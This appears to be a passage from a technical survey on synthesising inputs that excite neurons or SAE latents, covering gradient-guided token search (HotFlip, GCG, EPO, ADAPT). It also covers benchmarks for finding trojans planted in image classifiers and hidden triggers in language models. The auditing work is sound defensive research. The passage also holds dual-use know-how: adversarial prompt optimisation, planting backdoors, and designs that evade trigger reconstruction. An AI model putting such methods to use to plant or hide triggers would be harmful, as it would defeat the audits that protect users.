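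A compromise, called the Gumbel-softmax approximation, is to search over mixtures of tokens and gradually push each mixture towards a single token. DEXTER also uses this method to choose words for its image prompts. Each token has a score, and a softmax of the scores divided by a *temperature* gives the weights in the mixture. If two tokens score 2 and 1, their weights are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, but the first token gets almost all the weight at a temperature of 0.1. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018), Poerner, Roth and Schütze used this method on a small model and found phrases that excited its neurons more than the best phrases in a corpus.

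It was much less reliable on BERT. In one run that Bäuerle and Wexler examined, the word "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but it had little weight in the early mixtures. As the temperature fell, the search could no longer return to it, and was left with three word fragments that barely activated the neuron. Bäuerle and Wexler also found a neuron that responded strongly to "for" but not to the words with the most similar embeddings. Gradient ascent is unlikely to find such a word, because the activation doesn't rise as the search approaches it.

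### Estimating the effect of a swap

More successful methods use only real tokens and choose which swaps to try by using the gradient to estimate each swap's effect. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate to find single-character changes that would make a text classifier give the wrong label, but it works equally well for tokens.

The estimate starts from a *one-hot* vector, a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the current token and 0 for all the others. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same result as looking up the token's embedding but, unlike the lookup, has a gradient with respect to the vector's entries. One backward pass therefore gives a gradient value for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt.

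Let $e_a$ be the embedding of the current token $a$, and $g$ the gradient of the activation with respect to that embedding. The one-hot entry for a token $b$ is $g^\top e_b$, and the estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $b$ is the difference between their entries:

$$f(\text{after the swap})-f(\text{before}) \approx g^\top(e_b-e_a).$$

In the toy vocabulary, the gradient at token A is $(2, 1)$, which gives these estimates:

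| Swap | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0 |
| A to C | 3 | 2 |
| A to D | 6 | −3 |

The formula assumes that the activation changes at a constant rate from A to the new token. This is a good approximation for a tiny change in a pixel, but a swap covers the whole distance between two embeddings, and in this example the token with the highest estimated activation is the worst choice.

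The estimate is still useful because it takes so little computation. Even with BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, a ten-token prompt has more than 300,000 possible single-token swaps. Testing them all would take that many forward passes, whereas estimating them all takes one forward and one backward pass.

### Greedy token swapping

*Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG) combines the estimate with real tests. To excite an SAE latent, it goes through these steps:

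1. Start with a prompt of random tokens.
2. Estimate the effect of every swap, and shortlist the $k$ most promising tokens for each position. Cardoso and colleagues use $k=512$.
3. Create a batch of candidates that each differ from the prompt by one token, using tokens drawn at random from the shortlist.
4. Run the candidates through the model and keep the one with the highest activation.
5. Return to step 2.

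In the toy example, D would top the shortlist, but step 4 would reject it and keep C. The gradient only has to put some good tokens on the shortlist.

GCG usually returns a jumble of scripts, punctuation and word fragments. It also gets stuck at local maxima, prompts that no single token swap can improve. Because it always keeps the best candidate at each step, a lucky early swap can trap it in a part of the search space that contains nothing better.

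### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, extended GCG into *Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation* (EPO), which searches for prompts that are fluent as well as activating. EPO scores a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens by

$$L_\lambda(t)=f(t)-\lambda\,C(t), \qquad C(t)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Here $f(t)$ is the activation and $C(t)$ is the mean cross-entropy, which is low when a language model assigns each token a high probability given the tokens before it. Thompson and colleagues measured an average cross-entropy of 3.7 for 12-token excerpts from the Pile, the training data of the model they studied. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 40 per token. The standard deviation was 1.1, so they treat prompts with a cross-entropy below about 6 as within the training distribution.

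The same objective works for an output token if $f$ is the margin by which the token's logit exceeds the highest other logit. Thompson and colleagues also reject any prompt that contains the target word, because the search would otherwise often just repeat that word.

The best value of $\lambda$ depends on the unit and on how readable the prompt needs to be, and nobody knows it in advance. EPO therefore maintains a population of $M$ prompts, with a different $\lambda$ for each slot:

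1. Fill the slots with random tokens or with prompts that the user supplies.
2. For each prompt, compute the one-hot gradient of the whole objective, including the fluency term, and shortlist the top $k$ tokens for each position.
3. Create $r$ children of each prompt, each with one token replaced from the shortlist.
4. Compute the activation and cross-entropy of all $M \times r$ children.
5. For each slot, select the child with the highest $L_\lambda$ for that slot's $\lambda$, whichever prompt it came from, and return to step 2.

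Thompson and colleagues use eight slots, values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10, and 32 children per prompt. GCG corresponds to a single slot with $\lambda=0$.

Suppose one round produces three children, P, Q and R. The last three columns give their scores for different values of $\lambda$, with the winner in bold.

| Child | Activation | Cross-entropy | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
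| P | 8 | 9 | **7.1** | −1 | −37 |
| Q | 6 | 4 | 5.6 | **2** | −14 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 0 | **−12** |

P wins when $\lambda$ is below 0.4, Q wins between 0.4 and 3, and R wins above 3. Eight slots share these three prompts, so several will hold the same one. EPO allows this, and Thompson and colleagues report that forcing the slots to hold different prompts worked substantially worse.

The three children form a *Pareto frontier*, meaning that none of them is beaten by another on both activation and fluency. After the run, a user can look along the frontier and decide how much strangeness to accept. However, the slots may not cover the whole frontier. A fourth child with an activation of 4 and a cross-entropy of 3.5 would also be on it, but no value of $\lambda$ would select that child, because Q beats it when $\lambda$ is below 4 and R beats it when $\lambda$ is above 2.

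The range of $\lambda$ also has to suit the size of the unit's activations. If all the activations in the table were ten times larger, $\lambda=1$ would select P instead of Q. Activation sizes vary a lot between latents and layers, so settings that give readable prompts for one latent may give gibberish for another.

EPO also gets stuck, and its main remedy is to restart. Every 30 rounds, it draws a random value of $\lambda$ between 0.667 and 6 and keeps only the best prompt for that value. A restart would never keep P, which is the best prompt only when $\lambda$ is below 0.4. It would keep Q about 44% of the time and R about 56%. Each restart therefore returns the search to fairly fluent text, from which it can raise the activation again by a different route.

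A search that changes one token at a time can miss improvements that require changing two tokens together, and restarts don't solve this. Suppose a latent responds to "avocado", which the model splits into two tokens, "avoc" and "ado". Inserting either token alone makes the text much less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search rejects both swaps, although making them together would improve both fluency and activation.

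### Variations on the basic search

Much of the later work on EPO changes which prompts it starts from or which candidates it tries. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026) uses EPO to find prompts that push a model's activations away from a direction associated with an unwanted trait, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. Starting from a related phrase like "Please answer honestly" gives more fluent results than starting from random tokens. The search also appends each candidate to a changing batch of questions. This favours prompts that work in more than one context, much as pasting a patch into many photographs favours patches that work in more than one image.

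In *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) added mutations that can replace several tokens at once or swap two tokens within a prompt. The models they studied gave high probability to odd fragments such as "increa" and "maneu" at the start of a text, so the fluency term kept producing these fragments as the first token. Placing the usual opening of a chat message before the prompt helped, because the optimised text no longer came first.

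### EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) address the "avocado" problem by occasionally having another model rewrite much of a prompt at once. Their method has two versions, both of which return the rewritten prompts to EPO for more token swaps.

Every 50 steps, *EPO-Assist* sends GPT-4o the current candidates, ranked by activation, and prompts it to write grammatical paraphrases of the best ones and new texts that test different guesses about what excites the latent. GPT-4o gets no description of the latent, so it has to infer the pattern from the candidates. If EPO has found a garbled prompt about avocados and limes, GPT-4o might write an ordinary sentence about guacamole, which EPO would be unlikely to reach through single swaps.

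*EPO-Inpainting* keeps the tokens on which the latent is most active and replaces most of the others:

1. Every 15 steps, it freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations.
2. It freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25%, to preserve some of the sentence's structure.
3. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, fills in the rest. Ordinary language models predict each token from the text before it, whereas LLaDA uses the text on both sides of a gap.

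In Graham and colleagues' 36-token prompts, this freezes nine tokens because of their activations and about seven at random, and LLaDA rewrites the other 20 or so. The method needs a separate score for each token, so it works for a latent, which has an activation at every position, but not for the difference between two output logits, which is a single number for the whole prompt.

The tokens on which a latent is most active are not always the ones that cause the activation. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge may be most active on "Bridge" only because "Golden Gate" came before it. If LLaDA replaces "Golden Gate", the activation may disappear. EPO measures the activation of the new prompt, so the rewrite would be wasted but would not produce a false result.

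As with image generators, a rewritten prompt can contain details that come from the second model and have nothing to do with the latent. Thompson and colleagues describe a check that could reveal them. For each position in a finished prompt, they try 32 other tokens and record how far the activation falls. The exact token matters if even the best alternative lowers the activation sharply, and it is probably filler if none of the alternatives makes much difference.

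### Beam search and ADAPT

*Beam search* keeps a set of prompts, called the beam, and extends each one with several tokens that the language model predicts are likely to come next. It then keeps the extended prompts with the highest activations and repeats. The method needs no gradients, and a single forward pass both measures a prompt's activation and predicts its next token. The text tends to be fluent even without a penalty, because every added token is one of the model's likely predictions.

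When the search scores a prompt by the activation at its last token, however, adding a token changes where the activation is measured. Cardoso and colleagues give the example of a latent that responds only to the token "foo". Once the beam contains a prompt ending in "foo", only adding another "foo" keeps the activation high, so the search ends with "foo foo foo" and never improves the text before the first "foo".

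The paper's own method, ADAPT, combines beam search with token swaps. Each of its main parts addresses a different way the earlier methods get stuck.

ADAPT starts with beam searches from many single tokens instead of a random prompt, which may have no single swap that leads towards the latent's pattern. The beam searches can also insert tokens in the middle of a prompt, which lets them improve the earlier context without moving the last token. ADAPT carries forward the best prompts from any stage of the beam search, including short ones.

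In EPO, all candidate prompts compete for the same slots, so the population can soon consist of small variations on one prompt. If that prompt is at a local maximum, so are the others. ADAPT divides its prompts into groups, three in the main experiments, and reserves slots for the best prompts in each. The remaining slots go to the candidates that improve most on their own group's previous best, with a limit on how many each group can get. A group whose activation is low but rising quickly can therefore get more slots than a group with a higher activation that has stopped improving.

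Cardoso and colleagues found that the one-hot estimate is noisy and tends to undervalue some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. Good swaps can therefore be left off the gradient's shortlist. To allow for this, ADAPT chooses at random in each round between swaps from the shortlist and *logit swaps*, which take a replacement from the model's own predictions for that position. Logit swaps need no backward pass, so ADAPT keeps more prompts in the rounds that use them.

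**A rising fluency penalty.** The way to a strongly activating prompt may lead through clumsy text, and a strict penalty from the start would block it. In round $i$, ADAPT uses the weight

$$\lambda_i=\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1+e^{-s(i-i_{\text{mid}})}},$$

where $i_{\text{mid}}$ is the round in which the weight rises fastest and $s$ controls how abruptly it rises. With $\lambda_{\max}=3$, $s=0.5$ and $i_{\text{mid}}=12$, the weight is 0.007 at the start, 1.5 in round 12 and almost 3 in round 25.

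Users can also set a threshold $\tau$, so that only the excess $\max(0,\,C(t)-\tau)$ is penalised. With a threshold of 4, neither Q nor R from the earlier table would be penalised, and P would have an excess of 5. P would rank first early in the search, and Q would rank first once $\lambda_i$ exceeded 0.4. R would never rank first, however large $\lambda_i$ became. The threshold stops the search from reducing activation to make already fluent text more predictable.

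### How fluency limits out-of-distribution reach

The fluency term is a prior, and we can work out how much improbability it will tolerate. If $p(t)$ is the probability that the language model gives to the whole prompt, then $C(t)=-\log p(t)/n$. Multiplying EPO's objective by $n/\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{n}{\lambda}L_\lambda(t)=\log p(t)+\beta f(t), \qquad \beta=\frac{n}{\lambda}.$$

The best prompt for a given $\lambda$ is therefore the most probable prompt under $q(t)\propto p(t)\,e^{\beta f(t)}$, the same kind of reweighted distribution that Zhou and colleagues propose for images. For a 12-token prompt with $\lambda=1$, one extra unit of activation offsets a drop in the prompt's probability by a factor of $e^{12}$, or about 160,000. With $\lambda=10$, the factor is only 3.3.

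As with images, the peak of this distribution may not resemble a typical sample. Shabalin and colleagues therefore warn that EPO's prompts do not show how often different kinds of text would excite a latent.

Because the penalty uses an average over tokens, it affects some rare inputs much more than others. A trigger token to which the model gives a probability of one in a million has a cross-entropy of 13.8. In a 12-token prompt whose other tokens average 3.7, it raises the mean to about 4.5, still well within the normal range. A password made of eight such tokens would raise the mean to 10.4. A moderate fluency penalty therefore still allows the search to find a single surprising word, but makes a string of random characters hard to find.

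Unusual combinations of latents can also be hard to excite. Shabalin and colleagues tried to excite a latent for legalisation and one for Wonder Woman on the same token, and succeeded only after giving the fluency penalty a very low weight.

How fluent the prompts should be depends on their purpose. Graham and colleagues want fluent prompts because such text is more likely to occur when people use the model, and they consider only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes prompts that repeat one word, which are very predictable to a language model. Cardoso and colleagues doubt that interpreting a latent requires fluency, because adding a constant penalty to GCG made it worse at exciting latents without making its prompts clearer.

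Low cross-entropy also doesn't guarantee that a person can read the text. Saini and colleagues treat it as a measure of how close a prompt is to the model's training distribution, and note that their most effective prompts were often fragmented or mixed several languages. Someone looking for mistakes in ordinary use would probably start with the fluent end of EPO's frontier. The less fluent end is more promising for finding a planted password, though most of the text there will be noise.

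### Paying per latent or per scan

Synthesis needs a new run for each latent, whereas one dataset scan can cover thousands. With the settings of Thompson and colleagues, EPO tests 256 prompts of 12 tokens in each of 300 rounds. That is about 0.9 million tokens per run, which takes around 200 seconds on one GPU. They compared some of the results with a scan of 500 million tokens, as many as EPO would process in about 540 runs. Judging roughly by token count, the scan therefore takes less compute than synthesis beyond about 540 latents, at one run each. The threshold is lower in practice because results vary between runs, so a latent may need several. With five runs per latent, it would be about 110 latents.

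The comparison also depends on the size of the scan. Shabalin and colleagues scanned about 3 million tokens for GPT-2, a small older model. With their EPO settings for the larger Gemma model, they test 1,024 prompts of 20 tokens in each of 750 rounds, which is about 15 million tokens for a single latent. A small scan can therefore take less compute than one synthesis run, but it is more likely to miss a rare trigger.

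Rewriting adds little time. A 150-step EPO run takes Graham and colleagues about 160 seconds. Calls to LLaDA add roughly 5 seconds to this, and calls to GPT-4o add roughly 20. The researchers run EPO three times per latent, which takes about eight minutes.

The website Neuronpedia already lists the dataset examples that most activate the latents of many public SAEs, so a researcher can look these up before deciding whether synthesis is worthwhile. No such list exists for a newly defined direction. Shabalin and colleagues recommend EPO mainly for this kind of work, where a researcher wants to examine a few individual directions while developing a method.

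## Experiments with faults planted in image classifiers

The fork trojan is one of twelve that Casper and colleagues planted in a single ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They ran nine synthesis methods on it and asked 1,000 people to identify the triggers from the images. This experiment is still the main test of whether synthesised images help people find a fault that the experimenters already know.

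### Twelve trojans in one network

There are three types of trojan. A *patch* trojan responds to a small picture pasted into the photograph. A *style* trojan responds to a photograph repainted with the colours and textures of another image. A *natural object* trojan responds to an object actually in the scene. Casper and colleagues chose the target classes at random.

| Type | Trigger | Works on | Wrong class | Success rate |
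|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji | Anything | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Patch | Clownfish | Anything | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Patch | Green star | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Patch | Strawberry | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Style | Jaguar | Anything | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Style | Elephant skin | Anything | Ice cream | 100% |
| Style | Jellybeans | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Style | Wood grain | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
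| Natural object | Fork | Anything | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Natural object | Apple | Anything | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Natural object | Sandwich | Anything | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Natural object | Donut | Anything | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

Casper and colleagues planted each patch or style trojan by altering one in every 3,000 photographs. The patches were 64 pixels wide in photographs 224 pixels wide, and their edges were blurred so that the network couldn't simply learn to detect a sharp border. For the natural-object trojans, they changed only labels, which is why they consider these the most realistic.

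The trojans reduced accuracy on clean validation photographs by 2.9 percentage points. Someone with the original network could therefore have noticed from this drop alone that something had changed, but not what the change was.

### Saliency methods that were given the trigger

Casper and colleagues gave 16 saliency methods photographs that already contained a trigger. They used the patch trojans, both in the ResNet-50 and in a VGG-19 with the same patches. For 100 photographs, they scored each saliency map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. The baseline was an edge detector, which outlines shapes in the photograph without using the network.

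Only six of the 16 methods beat the edge detector on average, five of them only modestly. The exception was *occlusion*, which covers one region of the photograph at a time and records how much the output changes. It beat the edge detector consistently, but Casper and colleagues warn that it tends to miss very small features, very large ones and sets of features that act together.

The scoring was somewhat harsh, because a network might recognise the smiley by its mouth alone. A map that marked a quarter of the patch and nothing else would be a good clue, but its correlation with the full mask would be only 0.48.

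Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less", because these tools had no access to images containing the trigger. The synthesis tools do seem to have been given less, but the results don't show how much better one kind of tool is than the other, because a computer scored the saliency maps while people judged the synthesised pictures.

### What people saw in the synthesised pictures

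Casper and colleagues used each synthesis method to make 100 pictures per trojan and kept the ten with the best loss. They recruited ten groups of 100 people. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each trojan, participants tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would score 12.5%. The wrong options resembled the trigger in colour or meaning.

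Four of the methods used plain feature visualisation. "Target" pictures maximise the logit of the wrong class, and "inner" pictures maximise the activations of ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that raise this logit. Each came in a Fourier and a CPPN version, the two image representations described earlier. RFLA-Perturb is the original method for robust feature-level adversaries. The table gives the percentage of people who chose the right trigger, averaged over the four trojans of each type.

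| Method | Patch | Style | Natural object | All twelve | Fork only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 | 1 |
| Inner, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| Target, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| Inner, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 | 39 |
| Target, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 | 83 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 | 90 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 | 98 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 | 1 |
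| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 | 71 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 | 88 |

The best single method scored 47%. Showing people all nine methods together raised this to 49%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the correct answers were presumably lucky guesses. If everyone who failed to recognise the trigger guessed at random among the eight options, a score of 47% would mean that about 40% recognised it.

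Every method failed on **style triggers**. The average score was 14%, barely above chance, even though these trojans were among the most reliable in the network. The highest score for any style trojan was 45%, for TABOR on jellybeans, and even that was probably an accident. Casper and colleagues say that TABOR's pictures looked essentially like random noise, which may just have resembled jellybeans more than the other options.

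Results for patches and natural objects were much better, but they depended heavily on the method. For each of these eight trojans, at least one method led 69% or more of its group to the right answer, but that method varied between trojans, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which one to trust. For example, SNAFUE led 97% of people to the apple, compared with 1% for the adversarial patch. Pooling the pictures didn't fully solve this, because the good ones were mixed with the bad. RFLA-Gen led 69% of people to the strawberry, compared with 35% for the pooled pictures.

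Results for the fork differed sharply between two similar methods. Almost everyone recognised it in the pictures from RFLA-Perturb. Only 1% did in those from RFLA-Gen, which uses the same kind of generator but adjusts its weights instead of its activations. That is far below chance, so the RFLA-Gen pictures must have steered people towards a wrong option. An auditor who had only RFLA-Gen would probably have named the wrong object.

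The CPPN version of the method, which synthesises an image from scratch to maximise a class's logit, revealed the fork trigger for the cicada class to 83% of people. It revealed the donut trigger to only 4%, possibly because maximising a logit can miss a trigger that is weaker than the class's own features.

The Fourier version of the same search scored 10% on the fork and 12% overall. Both versions maximised the same logit in the same network, so the difference must come from the prior and the optimiser settings.

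Pictures of inner neurons were less useful than pictures of the target logit in the CPPN version (24% against 37%), and no better in the Fourier version. Casper and colleagues think this is probably because a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and because a neuron that contributes to the wrong class also responds to many things unrelated to the trigger. The software also sometimes failed to optimise an inner neuron and returned a plain grey square, which may have contributed.

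Casper and colleagues also gave the test to CLIP. Its average confidence in the right answer ranged from 6% to 21%, depending on the method, while people's scores ranged from 12% to 47%. The two measures aren't identical, but CLIP was clearly not a substitute for people. Every new method therefore needs another group of participants, which makes such benchmarks expensive to extend.

The ranking is also uncertain because there were only twelve trojans. RFLA-Perturb beat the target CPPN pictures by 10 percentage points on average, but the gap varied so much between trojans that its standard error is about 10 points. A different set of twelve trojans could easily have reversed the order.

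### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues then ran a competition on the benchmark from September 2023 to March 2024. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists two tasks. The first was to submit ten pictures or captions for each of the twelve trojans and beat the 49% record with a new group of 100 people. The second was to identify four more natural objects that Casper and colleagues had secretly planted as triggers in the same network.

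RFLA-Gen2, by Yun and colleagues, won the first task and set a new record. FEUD, which redraws a rough patch with a diffusion model, came second, followed by TextCAVs and Prototype Generation. Reese and colleagues report per-trojan scores for FEUD that average 45%, so only the winner beat the old record.

FEUD's scores again varied widely. With FEUD, 85% of people correctly chose the fork, for which its intermediate caption was "there is a fork that is sitting on a plate with a fork". Only 3% chose correctly for the apple, where the caption described someone holding a blue and green object, and 5% for elephant skin, where it described a plate of food with bananas. FEUD's average score over the four style trojans was exactly at chance.

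In the second task, the entrants had no list of options to choose from, which makes it closer to a real audit. These were their guesses:

| Entry | Spoon (→ lawn mower, 24.2%) | Carrot (→ drum, 32.2%) | Chair (→ coho salmon, 17.6%) | Potted plant (→ punching bag, 40.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
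| FEUD | Spoon | *Basket* | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | *Christmas tree* |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | *Barrel* | *White dog* | *Boxing gloves* |

The column headings give each trojan's target class and success rate, and the wrong guesses are in italics. The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" as correct.

These results are more encouraging than the survey scores. Four of the five entries found at least three of the triggers, including the chair, which worked on fewer than one in five photographs. The entrants were researchers who knew their own tools and could try several approaches, whereas the survey participants saw ten pictures and could not investigate further. The second task therefore shows what a specialist can do with a method, while the survey shows how much of the answer is visible in the pictures.

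### Finding the triggers from words

TextCAVs found all four secret triggers without synthesising any images. Angus Nicolson's entry built on an older method that needed a set of example photographs for each concept, such as stripes, to find a direction for it in the network's activation space. *TextCAVs* (2024) replaces the photographs with the concept's name:

1. Train a linear layer that converts CLIP's representations into the activations of the network under study.
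2. Pass the name of a concept, such as "fork", through CLIP's text encoder and then through this layer. The result is a direction $v_c$ in the network's activation space.
3. Measure how fast the logit $s_k$ of a class rises as the activations $h$ move in that direction:

$$S_{c,k} = v_c^\top \nabla_h s_k(h).$$

4. Do the same for an ordinary ImageNet network, and rank the concepts by how much more sensitive the trojaned network is.

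The last step matters because the cicada logit should be sensitive to many insect-related concepts. Suppose its sensitivity to "insect" is 5.0 in the trojaned network and 4.9 in the ordinary one, and its sensitivity to "fork" is 2.0 and 0.1. Ranking by the trojaned network alone would put "insect" first, but ranking by the difference puts "fork" first, because its difference is 1.9 and that of "insect" is only 0.1.

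Nicolson got the list of concepts by prompting a language model for words similar to each ImageNet class name. The automatic version can only find triggers on that list, although a user can test a new word almost instantly. A synthesised picture can show something nobody thought to list. But when the trigger is a common object with a common name, as all four secret triggers were, checking a long list of words may be quicker and give results that are easier to interpret.

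RFLA-Gen2, the other entry that found all four, also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. The other three entries used methods without this comparison, and found three, three and one. With five entries this could be a coincidence, but a clean network is an obvious advantage because it shows which associations are new. Auditors seldom have one, except perhaps when the network was fine-tuned from a public model that is still available.

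### Detecting that a network is abnormal

An auditor may first want to know whether anything is wrong with a network. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether abnormal networks produce visualisations that look different from those of normal ones. They collected 24 abnormal ResNet-50s, covering seven kinds of abnormality, and 12 normal ones that differed from each other only in their random training seed.

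The one synthesis method they tested was the *caricature*. Given a photograph $x$, it synthesises an image $x'$ that produces a similar but exaggerated pattern of activations $h_\ell$ in a chosen layer:

$$x'=\arg\max_{x'}\; h_\ell(x')^\top h_\ell(x).$$

Denain and Steinhardt used a separate network to measure how different the pictures looked, so nobody had to interpret them. A suspect network's score was the average distance between its caricature and those of the normal networks, divided by the average distance among the normal networks' caricatures. They averaged this score over 50 ordinary photographs and seven layers, and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every normal network. They ran the same test on four saliency methods, including Integrated Gradients.

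| Abnormality | Networks | Detected by caricatures | Detected by Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained to resist adversarial examples | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Trained on stylised images | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Spurious cue | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Trained on blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The first three kinds usually lower accuracy noticeably, so a test set would reveal most of them. Among the subtler kinds, caricatures detected all six backdoored networks using photographs that didn't contain the trigger. This suggests the backdoor had changed how the networks represented ordinary images. However, half of these backdoors involved altering 30% to 50% of the training data, compared with one photograph in 3,000 for a patch trojan in the other benchmark.

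The spurious cue was a class number printed in the corner of some training images. Of the seven planted faults, this is probably the closest to one that arises naturally, because the cue accompanies the correct label. Caricatures revealed the fault in only one of the four networks that had learned the cue.

In a second test, Denain and Steinhardt checked whether the score was higher for photographs on which the network behaved abnormally. They used 40 ordinary photographs and 40 with the trigger or cue, and measured the probability that a random abnormal photograph scored higher than a random ordinary one. For backdoors, this probability was 0.94 or more with all four saliency methods. With caricatures it was often near 0.5 (chance), although it was between 0.69 and 0.93 at the deepest layer. For spurious cues, it was near chance at most layers.

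The saliency methods did far better here than in the test by Casper and colleagues, but the task was easier because a map only had to look different from those of normal networks, not outline the trigger. According to Denain and Steinhardt, the later benchmark showed that most saliency methods could roughly locate the trigger but did not beat the edge detector.

The US research programme on trojans that Reese and colleagues summarise tested the same yes-or-no judgement on a larger scale. Its teams received many networks, some clean and some trojaned, and estimated the probability that each was trojaned. In five rounds on image classifiers between 2020 and 2022, the best trigger-reconstruction entry gave a random trojaned network a higher probability than a random clean one 86% to 93% of the time. Another team's figures in three of these rounds ranged from 61% to 71%.

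Reese and colleagues caution that trigger reconstruction works poorly when several triggers lead to the same class. They also describe GRASP, a way of planting trojans that evade gradient-based reconstruction, so whoever plants a fault partly controls how hard it is to find. The Trojan Detection Challenge, which Song, Poovendran and colleagues organised, focused on trojans designed to be hard to detect.

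*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) describes a method that needs no photographs. For each pair of classes, it starts from noise and steers a diffusion model towards an image that raises the probability of one class relative to the other. It returns a decision about whether the network is trojaned and, if so, a reconstructed trigger. This doesn't test whether a person could say what the trigger is. No test of that from 2025 or 2026 has superseded the 2023 benchmark and the competition that followed it.

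### How far planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted associations tend to be unusually strong, and Casper and colleagues call the benchmark a "basic sanity check" in the competition report.

Within the benchmark, though, stronger trojans weren't easier to find. Style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of photographs, but nobody could reliably identify them. Natural object triggers worked on only 31% to 43% and were the easiest for the best methods to identify. Four of five entries found the weakest secret trigger, a chair, and three found the strongest, a potted plant. The form of the trigger seems to have mattered more than its strength, at least over this range. The benchmark has no trojan that works on, for example, 2% of photographs, so it doesn't test whether the same methods would find one.

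The random choice of target classes may make a bigger difference. A fork is obviously out of place in a picture synthesised for "cicada". But when a network learns by itself to use forks as evidence for a dish, the picture shows a fork beside food, and a viewer may see nothing wrong. Natural spurious features usually come from things that appear together, so viewers might not be able to tell even from a clear picture that the network relies on the wrong thing.

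Some of SNAFUE's wrong guesses in the competition may have been real weaknesses that the network had before anyone tampered with it. SNAFUE returned boxing gloves for "punching bag" and a barrel for "drum". Neither was the planted trigger, but ImageNet photographs of punching bags may well include boxing gloves, and a barrel looks rather like a drum. The benchmark counts these answers as failures because it lists only the planted faults. A copy/paste test with real boxing gloves could have checked whether they were a real weakness.

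The participants also had information that an auditor would lack. They knew that a fault existed, and the methods received the target class. For triggers that work on only one kind of object, the methods that paste patches also received photographs of that object. An auditor of an ImageNet classifier would have 1,000 possible target classes to consider, and nearly a million pairs of source and target classes.

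With so many candidates, false alarms matter, but the survey didn't measure them. Every question had a right answer among its options, no question offered "no trigger", and nobody saw pictures from a clean network. If meaningless pictures led an auditor to suspect a fault in 5% of clean classes, 1,000 clean classes would produce about 50 false leads. Reese and colleagues report a related difficulty with object detectors. Some synthesised patches work on ordinary networks more than half the time, which makes them hard to distinguish from reconstructed triggers.

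Finally, Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the public would easily recognise. That suits a test of whether people can interpret the pictures, but real networks may also rely on textures or combinations that have no everyday name. The failure on style triggers suggests these could be much harder, although the competition report notes that style triggers may be too difficult for crowdworkers to interpret from any picture.

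Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made their tests easy, so they treat failing one as strong evidence that a method is not sensitive enough, whereas Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly a failure on their benchmark counts against a tool. Both positions seem reasonable for the claims they concern. If people using Fourier pictures perform at chance on twelve strong trojans, the pictures are unlikely to help them find a weaker fault of the same kind. But TABOR's noisy patches may still help flag a suspicious network automatically, because that doesn't require anyone to recognise the trigger.

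RFLA-Perturb had no information about forks, yet 98% of people saw one in its pictures for "cicada". This success shows that synthesised pictures can reveal an object the network depends on, and not only what the prior or the viewer puts there. The benchmark contains only planted faults, so it can't be used to estimate how often the method would find natural ones.

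## Experiments on language models

Most experiments on text compare the activation that a synthesised prompt produces with the highest activation in a large body of ordinary text. The comparison tests how well the search works and sometimes shows what a unit responds to beyond that text. A few experiments look for planted triggers, as in the image benchmark, and their results are much weaker.

### The "example" neuron

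In the first detailed case, from 2024, Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and looked most closely at neuron 5 in layer 10. Activations above 5 came almost entirely from phrases that introduce an example, such as "for example", "i.e.", "so if" and the Spanish "ejemplo". Many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5.

EPO also found misspellings like "exmaple" and "Exsample", and odd combinations like "ie for example" and "example f.ie.". Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases separately, so a prompt that contains more than one activates it more strongly. They found no such combinations in their search of the Pile. They think a scan could find "exmaple", but only in a large dataset. A user could easily type "exmaple", so it is a realistic input that a description based on a small corpus might not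 cover.

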